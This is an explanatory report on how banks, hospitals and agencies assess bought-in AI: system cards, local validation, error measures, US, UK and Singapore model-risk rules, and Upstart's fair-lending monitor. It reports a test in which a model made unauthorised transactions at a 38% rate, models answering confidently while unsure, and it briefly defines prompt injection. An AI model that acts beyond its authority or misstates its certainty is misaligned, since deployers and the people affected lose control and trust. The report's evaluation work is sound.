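# Assessing and assuring AI in banks, hospitals and public agencies

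## What has to be assured, and by whom

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse and to write up consultations, and public agencies use it to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Most of these organisations did not build the technology and cannot fully inspect it. AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. The developer provides some of this evidence by testing the system before selling it. The practical problem of the field is to work out how far those tests apply to a particular organisation, and what that organisation must find out for itself.

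In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that reports its tests of the model, gives Opus 5 a score of 67.1% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health with more than 48,000 marking criteria by experts. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that uses Opus 5 to read a patient's records and write a one-page summary before an appointment. The hospital needs to know things that the HealthBench score does not measure: whether the software finds an allergy mentioned in a scanned letter, whether it confuses a father's illness with the patient's, how often a doctor with a few minutes to spare will catch a mistake, and what happens when the supplier switches to a newer model.

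### The model and the application

A model is the trained or statistical component that turns inputs into a score, a label or text. An application is the whole working system around a model: the data feeds, written instructions, software, screens and the staff who act on what they see. The developer builds the model or the application, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the application. Often one company develops a model, a second builds an application on it and a hospital deploys the result. Simple automation, such as a fixed rule that compares two databases and triggers a letter, contains no model in this sense, though it can go wrong in many of the same ways.

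OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how much a model's behaviour can depend on how it is set up. OpenAI gave several of its models tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions in realistic office software and counted the unintended consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%. When the same model had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate was 7.4%. Anthropic found a similar effect with Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface. A supplier that builds a hospital application through that interface has to supply its own instructions, so the hospital depends on how carefully the supplier writes them.

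### What a laboratory tests and what it leaves to others

The Opus 5 system card is 194 pages long. It covers whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well it attacks computer systems, whether it misleads users, how it responds to people at risk of suicide, and how good it is at programming and mathematics. One chapter covers the model's own welfare. The healthcare section is two pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with outside testers on some subjects.

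A deployer can still learn a good deal from such a document. In most of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 resists prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for the model to obey) better than its predecessor. This matters to any organisation whose software will read letters from outsiders. Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently while unsure, and it invented facts slightly more often than the previous version despite being more accurate overall. A hospital could therefore look for confident errors in its own trial.

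The health scores are harder to use. Anthropic gave the model no tools or customised instructions for HealthBench, whereas a record-summary application consists largely of both. A correction that penalises long answers lowers the score from 67.1% to 57.8%. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers, and automated graders need checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI models that grade other models' medical output, cautions that a grader that does well on a benchmark or in one hospital system may do worse in another setting.

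OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of its figures. It builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not describe ordinary traffic. It also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and it treats the result as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety among outside customers. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests, so a hospital that copied the scores into its approval file on release day would have recorded incorrect ones.

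The laboratories hand over much of the remaining responsibility through their terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires human review of recommendations about an individual's diagnosis or treatment, credit, access to healthcare and public benefits, among other fields. The reviewer must be qualified, have the authority to change the recommendation and review it before anyone acts on it. The individual must also be told that AI played a part. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions in medicine, credit and essential government services without human review, and state that the rules do not replace legal or professional duties.

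Anthropic's review requirement does not apply to internal summarising or drafting that stops short of the recommendation, an exclusion that probably covers the hospital's record summaries. Where the law allows, it also excludes decisions wholly favourable to the individual, such as granting a benefit, although an agency that pays a benefit in error may later demand the money back. Neither company's policy requires deployers to show that the application works on their own cases.

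### From stated use to withdrawal

Assurance begins with a stated use, and a narrow use is easier to test. "Summarise records" gives a tester very little information. Specifying that the records are the last two years of letters, and that the reader is a diabetes consultant who has the full record open, lets the tester work out which omissions would matter. The deployer then assesses the risks: what could go wrong, who would suffer, how badly, and whether anyone would notice in time.

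Validation checks, normally before use, whether a model performs as intended and where its limits lie. Local validation does the same on the deployer's own population, data and workflow. One common method is to run the application on live cases while staff work without seeing its output, then compare its results with theirs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that a quick read-through is not enough for clinical summaries, because a summary can be fluent and largely accurate and still change the clinical meaning of the record.

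Someone then has to approve the application, which means accepting the risks that remain. A safety case can support that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it shows the approver which claims rest on the developer's tests and which on local ones. Approval often depends on human review, in which a person checks an output before it takes effect. How well review works depends on the reviewer's time, knowledge and authority, so a careful deployer measures how many errors its reviewers catch.

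After approving an application, the organisation monitors it by repeatedly measuring its performance in use, and withdraws it if performance falls too far. It helps to agree in advance what result would lead to withdrawal, because a year later staff will have arranged their work around the application and the people who bought it will have reasons to wait for more data.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the later steps were carried out for Hyperscribe, software that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. Each change to the software had to pass a controlled experiment before release. Clinicians also sent in 107 comments over three months. One clinician reported that the software had recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as the patient's own. Error reports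 fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, after a series of repairs. The fall is encouraging, but it is only in the share of comments that reported errors, and it doesn't account for faulty notes that nobody commented on.

### Who can check

The team that built or bought the application usually checks it first. That team knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in a favourable result. The Hyperscribe study has this weakness because staff of Canvas Medical, the company behind the software, led it. Using an independent internal unit, whose members neither built the model nor depend on its success, removes some of this conflict of interest while keeping access to confidential data. US bank supervisors have long expected this kind of separation, although their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI.

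Outside testers are freer still, but they see only what their client or the developer shows them, and their findings depend on what they set out to test. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) lists financial services and healthcare among the fields where validation is especially critical. But many of the methods it surveys examine the model, for example by interpreting its internal processes or attacking it with hostile inputs. That is different from testing a whole application, as outside testers in Singapore did with 17 generative AI applications.

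A regulator can demand documents that a supplier withholds from its customers, and can compare many deployers at once. Courts can also compel disclosure and give an injured person a remedy, but only after somebody sues, and they rule on whether the organisation broke the law. Neither is likely to know that an alert in one hospital has begun to fail until somebody there has measured it.

That leaves a lot of work to organisations that may not be able to do it. *Local validation*, a 2023 guidance page from Health Education England, then responsible for training the country's health service staff, drew on interviews about confidence in AI. The interviewees saw a risk in "blind" acceptance of validations from elsewhere, but doubted that every site could keep doing its own. Some suggested giving the job to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to a central body.

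Developing the marking criteria was the main expense in testing Hyperscribe. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on criteria for 823 cases, while computing for seven versions of the software cost about $25,000. Once the criteria existed, testing another version cost roughly $3,600. A central body could therefore develop the criteria once and share them, which looks sensible for small clinics, but it could not find out how the software behaves with a particular clinic's records and staff.

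### Measuring errors

Most of the evidence about an application that flags some people and not others comes from a few measures. All of them need a ground truth, the answer that testers treat as correct, such as a later diagnosis or a loan default. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the application flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

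The staff who answer the flags mostly experience the PPV, and this depends on prevalence, the share of people in the population who are true cases:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the fraction of the whole population that receives a correct flag. The denominator is that fraction plus the fraction that receives a wrong one. For example, two hospitals might each run an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people.

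| | 2% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 1,000 |
| True cases flagged | 160 | 800 |
| Non-cases flagged | 980 | 900 |
| All flags | 1,140 | 1,700 |
| PPV | 14% | 47% |

Staff at the hospital with 2% prevalence examine about seven flagged patients to find one true case, while staff at the other examine about two. The model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are identical in both places. A developer could report all three honestly, and about six in seven alerts at the hospital with few cases would still be false. Even with specificity raised to 95%, only about a quarter of that hospital's alerts would be right. AUROC also doesn't show how the alert performs at the one cut-off score a hospital uses, because it summarises performance across every possible cut-off.

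These measures don't work well for generated text. An allergy omitted from a summary is like a missed case, and an invented one is like a false flag, but to count either, someone has to read the record and decide what the summary should have contained. The clinicians who wrote criteria for Shah and colleagues found it especially hard to write them for treatment plans, and a bad plan can harm a patient more than a clumsy sentence can.

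### Why local results differ

Local performance can differ from a developer's results because the population, the workflow or the way staff record data is not the same, or because something has changed over time.

Prevalence is the simplest difference between populations, but the mix of people also matters. An alert may miss more cases among patients with several illnesses than among those with one, so its sensitivity can change with the mix of patients. Anthropic notes that the quality of Opus 5's output varies by language, and a benefits office in a multilingual city would want to measure that variation.

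How data is recorded matters because an application can use only the data that reaches it. One hospital may enter allergies in a coded field while another leaves them in scanned letters. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected the language model GPT-4.1 to the records database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, using tools they wrote. The model retrieved information almost perfectly on simple tasks but had trouble with complex ones. Because the tools were built for Keio's database, a hospital that stores its records in another form would have to write and test its own.

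Workflow covers who sees an output, when, and what they do with it. At Duke University's health system in North Carolina, staff can put their own requests to Scout, an application that searches and summarises patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 completed tasks over 11 months, with 46,485 distinct prompts from more than 20 specialties. These counts show how quickly the use of a general tool extends beyond the tasks its testers had in mind, but they don't measure how often the answers were right.

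The last cause is drift, a change over time in the data, the model or its use that alters performance. Drift can be sudden, as it was when Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe. The median score stayed at about 84% through the first four versions, while the engineers reworked instructions and data formats, then rose to about 95% with the fifth. The rise coincided with newer versions of the underlying models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A clinic that had validated the fourth version would have had no local evidence of whether the fifth was better or worse until someone reran the tests.

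## How US banks validate models, and the 2026 exclusion of generative AI

Banks have scored borrowers with statistical models for decades, and US supervisors had guidance on examining credit-scoring models by 1997. The main text became the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC sent national banks the same guidance with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and also withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guidance.

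The new guidance keeps much of the 2011 method, but the agencies now ask for it less firmly. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves).

### Rating the risk of a loan-default model

A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model that estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within 12 months and sorts applicants into three bands. The average predicted default rate is 2% in the low-risk band, 5% in the middle band and 12% in the high-risk band. The bank's software automatically approves applicants in the first two bands and sends those in the high-risk band to loan officers.

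This model falls under SR 26-2 because it applies statistical theory to turn input data into a quantitative estimate. The agencies exclude spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules, so the rule that sends applicants in the high-risk band to a loan officer is not covered on its own, even though it determines what happens to them next.

The bank first considers the model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Suppose the developers built the model from loans made between 2021 and 2024, using dozens of variables, including income that applicants reported themselves. The developers are assuming that future borrowers will behave like those past borrowers. Their data also leave out people whom loan officers refused, because the bank knows the outcomes only of loans it made.

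Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. The agencies generally regard models that manage financial risk or help meet a regulatory requirement as riskier than other models. A model that guides $5 billion of personal lending is material on both counts.

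The same bank might use an equally complicated model to predict how many people will phone its call centre on a Monday. If that model fails, customers wait longer. The bank could reasonably call it immaterial, and the agencies accept that the bank may then only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for uses that would make it matter more.

A good model can also become risky when a bank uses it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. If the credit-card department set card limits using personal-loan scores, the predictions might be quite wrong for cards even if they were still accurate for personal loans. SR 26-2 describes further analysis of any such new use as sound practice.

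### Challenge and the inventory

The 2011 guidance called for "effective challenge" to counter developers' bias towards their own models. This meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on their incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 keeps the idea and calls for expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

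At the invented bank, a validator from another department might notice that unemployment did not rise seriously between 2021 and 2024, and ask for a test on loans from a worse period. She needs to know enough about credit to see the problem, and her bonus should not depend on the launch date. If the head of lending can ignore her report and launch anyway, her criticism does not amount to effective challenge.

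In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that validation is generally done by staff who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result. The 2026 text gives more weight to the quality of the review than to the validators' place in the organisation. That helps a bank with few specialists, but it also gives a large bank an argument for keeping validators close to the developers.

The bank records the model in an inventory. A useful entry would name the owner, the permitted use, the data sources, the known weaknesses and the other models that use its scores as an input. Listing those other models helps the bank assess what the agencies call aggregate risk. If the models that set interest rates and loss reserves both use the default score, an error in the score affects both rates and reserves. SR 11-7 said banks should keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently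 retired. SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice and no longer mentions retired models.

### Soundness and outcomes

Validation has three parts in both texts. The first, conceptual soundness, covers the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. The validator at the hypothetical bank would check the typed-in incomes against payslips for a sample of borrowers. She would also check the model's performance on loans that the developers had held back and on loans made after the development period, since a model can fit data from that period well and do badly on later loans.

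The agencies suggest using measures of interpretability, or benchmarking against another model, when a machine-learning model is too complicated for anyone to justify each part from theory. For example, the validator could build a simple ten-variable scorecard and study the applicants on whom the two models disagree most. If the complicated model barely outperforms the scorecard, the bank may decide that the extra accuracy doesn't justify using a model that is harder to explain.

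The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Say the model predicted that 5% of the bank's 10,000 middle-band loans would default, or 500 loans, but 650 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 45, so it would be very unlikely to explain the gap of 150.

Borrowers don't default independently, because a rise in interest rates or a factory closure hits many of them at once. The validator therefore has to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual. The model may still rank borrowers as well as before, so its AUROC will look fine even though its predicted default rates are too low. The bank could then recalibrate the model, which means adjusting the predicted rates without rebuilding it.

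SR 26-2 recognises that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. The older guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

### Monitoring and the population stability index

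The third part is monitoring. The bank in the example has to wait a year to learn whether a loan defaulted, so it would like an earlier warning. Many lenders use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the scores of current applicants with the scores in the development data. SR 26-2 does not prescribe this index or any other.

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

"Expected" is the share of people in a band when the bank developed the model, "actual" is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bank calculates the product for each band and adds the results.

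| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb in credit scoring treats a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. By that rule, 0.063 needs no action, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. With 10,000 applications a month, the loan officers now have 3,000 cases to read, up from 2,000. Unless the bank hires more officers, each case gets less attention and the human review gets worse.

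The average predicted default rate among applicants has also risen, from 4.9% to 5.9%. The PSI formula contains no repayment data, so it can't distinguish between a model that has correctly identified riskier applicants and one that has started misreading a changed data field. The PSI would also have missed the trouble in the middle band, because defaults there could rise from 5% to 6.5% with the same mix of scores, and the PSI would be zero.

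Sample size also matters. The shift in the table is certainly real among 10,000 applicants, but with only 100, a shift that large would occur by chance in a few of every hundred samples. A bank that calculates the index for each of its small branches will waste some time on false alarms.

### Harm to customers

SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models.

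The consequences listed in the old definition all fall on the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation. Reputation is no longer on the list, and the Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that its examiners would stop considering reputational risk. Still, the 2011 wording was open enough that a validator could have counted a wrongly refused loan as an adverse consequence. Under the new wording, the validator has to show that the refusal costs money, presumably the bank's.

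Suppose the model gives 500 recent immigrants high-risk scores because their credit files are short, and loan officers refuse them, though all 500 would have repaid. The bank loses a little interest income, and the applicants go without a loan or pay more for one elsewhere. Outcomes analysis won't reveal the error, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The bank could detect it by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, but it would have to accept some defaults.

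The agencies deal with most harm to customers through other law. Footnotes in SR 26-2 allow for possible supervisory action over violations of law, and lenders must follow anti-discrimination rules whatever the model guidance contains. But compliance teams look for discrimination and validation teams look for losses, so an ordinary error that hurts all kinds of applicants equally and costs the bank little may be no one's responsibility.

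### The case for the change and the case against it

SR 26-2 is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with a lot of model risk may need it too. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They can therefore still act against a bank that loses heavily through a model it never tested. An examiner who finds an untested model that has not yet caused problems has weaker grounds for criticizing the bank than before.

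The argument from proportionality is good because reviewing every model annually, including the call-centre forecast, takes specialists away from the models that could do real damage. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. Banks had asked for a milder change. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby for retail banks, wanted the agencies to clarify the 2011 guidance for AI, but called that guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk.

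The agencies say they left out generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads this as a signal that definitive guidance is impractical at the current pace of change, and stresses that banks still have to face the risks. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, argues that the exclusion helps banks innovate by ending uncertainty about whether the old guidance applied. There was some uncertainty because the 2011 definition requires a model to produce quantitative estimates, and a paragraph of text is not obviously a quantitative estimate. The 2026 definition keeps this requirement.

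The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out the AI questions themselves. SR 26-2 does leave that job to banks, because a footnote directs them to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

Generative AI is changing so fast that detailed tests would be out of date within months, but that is a poor reason to withhold principles. Effective challenge works for any technology, and almost everything in SR 26-2 is equally general. Since the guidance is unenforceable, including generative AI would have put little burden on banks.

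Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She thinks the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

Smaller banks are a separate concern because many buy their models and employ few people who can test them. State regulators may do some of the checking. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

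### Why bought-in language models are hard to validate

Suppose the invented bank now buys software built on a language model. The software reads the payslips and bank statements of applicants in the high-risk band, extracts their income, and writes a one-paragraph note for the loan officer.

The bank doesn't know what data the model was trained on. Under SR 26-2, a bank should try to understand a vendor model's development data, among other things, but the developers of large language models disclose little about theirs. The validator can't check whether the training text included payslips from seasonal work or the sample documents in her test. A model trained on the test documents may do better on them than on the bank's real ones.

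Vendors of credit scores have long kept their formulas secret, but a bank can still test a formula by running it on ten years of its own loans and checking the scores against who repaid. That test doesn't work for the loan officer's note. Two experienced officers could write different notes from the same file, one pointing out that the overtime is seasonal and the other that the applicant has just changed jobs, and both could be right. Whether the applicant repays doesn't show which note was better, because repayment also depends on the officer's decision and the applicant's luck.

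The usual monitoring also doesn't work on free text. The PSI needs bands or categories, which free text lacks until somebody creates them, so the bank, like the company behind Hyperscribe, would have to pay experts to judge the output.

The supplier may also update the model between validations. The law firm Steptoe reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC thinks validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems that change in this way or give different answers to the same question. If the bank runs 15 applications on one supplier's model, a single update can alter all of them.

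Some of the work is easy to test, however. The validator can compare 1,000 extracted income figures with the applicants' payslips and count the errors. She has a formal reason to do so if the bank feeds those figures into its default model. That model is within the scope of SR 26-2, and the quality of its inputs is part of its inherent risk, so the excluded system's errors fall within scope when the default model uses its figures. The validator needs other methods to test the note, as outside testers later did for chatbots and drafted emails in Singapore.

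### What examiners ask about generative AI

Supervisors still ask banks about AI despite the exclusion. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, from June 2026, cites unnamed people who said that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about human oversight, suppliers and "kill switches". According to the same people, the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, rather than writing new rules. By October, according to Khaleej Times's *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), regulators were asking what limits banks place on AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down.

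On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new name for AI in general and doesn't refer specifically to AI that is smarter than humans. The framework came less than seven months after the agencies had called generative AI too novel for their guidance. Mayer Brown, in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, and notes that the OCC describes it as a "living document" that it expects to update. Updating the framework looks like a workable way to keep up with fast-changing technology.

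The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which is worded throughout as what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework has some good ideas, such as defining an application's purpose in testable terms and treating any action outside that purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. For the payslip reader, the purpose could be to extract income and summarise the documents without recommending approval or refusal. A note that ends "I would approve this loan" would then count as a control failure.

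The framework also ranks risk by the consequences of failure and the amount of authority a bank delegates, and gives much less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 excludes simple rules from its definition of a model, so a bank that relied on it alone could miss the payment agent.

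The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI also prompts examiners to consider harm to customers more clearly than the agencies' guidance on credit scorecards does. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the impact on customers among the factors that examiners may consider, and describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest tier covers tools that are under full human control and expose no sensitive data, and the highest covers partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or finances.

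It is still unclear how much of the older method carries over. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk principles "may be instructive" for development, validation and monitoring, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The OCC is more specific about human review. Steptoe reports that examiners may ask whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Examiners could first ask this about the loan officers whose caseload grew by half.

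Two other pieces of US policy were unfinished at the end of November 2026. In April the OCC had written that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but no request had appeared. *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (ABA Banking Journal, 2021) reports that the agencies had already asked banks in March 2021 how they used and controlled AI and whether the rules needed clarifying. The FDIC has since issued its own request, but it concerns technology examinations and mostly cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

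The agencies are also rewriting their guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which matters to banks that rent their language models. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives the new comment deadline as 16 December. Like SR 26-2, the proposed guidance is non-binding.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain sets the scope of its model rules differently. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement defines a model in much the same words as SR 11-7 but includes qualitative outputs as well as quantitative ones, so it can cover a language model that writes notes for loan officers. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions.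 Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which gives supervisors someone to question when it fails.

SS1/23 also applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which many smaller banks don't have. It covers a broader range of adverse consequences from models than SR 26-2 does, including breaches of law and damage to reputation, though these are again harms to the bank.

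The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, wrote separate guidelines for AI. The draft it released for consultation in November 2025 covers all financial institutions and expressly includes generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate the materiality of each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Reliance is a useful addition because a default model that advises a loan officer and one that approves loans by itself can have the same exposure and purpose, as the US guidance uses those terms, but the second model's errors reach customers without human review. The MAS draft also covers fairness and human oversight in the same document as testing and monitoring, which makes it less likely that effects on customers will be missed because the work is split between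 two teams.

### What outsiders can learn

In November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published a survey of 118 firms. Three-quarters of them already used AI. Only 34% reported a complete understanding of the AI technologies they used, while 46% reported a partial one, largely because other companies had built the models. Suppliers provided about a third of the AI uses that firms listed. Firms assessed their own understanding, so the survey could not identify those that overestimated it. It also predates the agents that examiners were asking about in 2026.

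Evidence on how often bank models fail is much harder to find. Banks write their validation reports for internal use and for their supervisors, and examination findings are confidential. The people who told CNA what examiners were asking spoke anonymously because the discussions were private. Disclosing a weakness in a credit model also helps a bank's competitors and may invite lawsuits. When loan losses rise, outsiders usually can't tell whether a bad model or a weak economy caused them.

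Nobody can calculate from public records how many models fail validation, or whether banks that practise effective challenge lose less money than those that don't. The American method is based on supervisors' experience and good sense, and it may well work. Discrimination in lending is one of the few areas where investigators have published what they found inside a lender's model.

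## Testing lending models for discrimination: Upstart and Earnest

A credit model can predict defaults well, pass a bank's validation and still reject Black applicants more often than white ones. Public documents on two companies show how outsiders looked for this kind of harm. Upstart, a California company whose software prices and approves personal loans for banks, let an independent monitor test its model and publish the results. Earnest, a student lender, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General, who alleged that it had never tested its models for discrimination.

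The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). It forbids disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. For decades regulators also read it to forbid disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention a protected group produces worse results for that group. Under that reading, a model that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group is unlawful if it serves no legitimate business need, or if a less discriminatory model would serve that need as well. The federal regulator abandoned this reading in 2026, after both investigations had ended.

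### What Upstart's monitor could examine

Upstart's model uses credit records and information lenders do not usually consider, including education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. In December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), let Relman Colfax choose the tests it reasonably thought appropriate after consulting the parties.

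The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, had also told Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models. Under the CFPB's 2020 letter, those test results went to the bureau, while the monitor's results were made public with commercial secrets removed.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes a three-stage lending process. The model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, which costs investors interest. Pricing software turns the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses anyone whose rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. The monitor ran this process on applicants from the first quarter of 2021 who met the basic criteria of at least one partner bank. It did not examine marketing, which affects who applies.

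Lenders outside the mortgage market rarely know an applicant's race, so Upstart supplied estimates based on surnames and neighbourhoods. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. The estimates were too unreliable for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants, so the monitor left those groups out.

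Before the tests began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also made an adjustment so that colleges with a large majority of minority students were level, on average, with the rest. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results can't show whether the campaigners were right about the old one.

### The adverse impact ratio

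The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the approval rate of a protected group divided by the approval rate of a comparison group. Suppose a lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants:

AIR = 48% / 60% = 0.80

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. US employment regulators have long used 0.80, the "four-fifths rule", as a rough threshold for concern. Relman Colfax used 0.90 because testers can change and re-test an automated credit model more easily than a hiring procedure. To reach 0.90, the lender in the example would have to approve 54% of Black applicants, 60 more in every 1,000.

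The monitor also required the gap to be statistically significant, since a gap among a small number of applicants may be due to chance. Even in a large sample, the ratio hides differences in refusal rates when most people get loans. Approval rates of 90% and 98% give a reassuring ratio of 0.92, although the first group is refused five times as often.

In early 2021, Black and female applicants to Upstart had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the approval ratio for Black applicants (their approval rate divided by their comparison group's) was below 0.90. It was still below 0.90 in early 2022. Gaps in interest rates stayed within the monitor's limits. The public reports omit the exact approval ratios, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap for Black applicants was slight or severe.

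The monitor did not adjust these figures for credit history, and it stressed that a low ratio alone does not prove a violation. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may well explain much of the gap, but a lender can't tell from them whether another model could predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

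Relman Colfax looked separately for proxies, variables that predict repayment largely because they reveal a protected characteristic. It found no evidence that individual variables acted as proxies for race. But a machine-learning model also combines variables, and Relman Colfax could not check the combinations with its method.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

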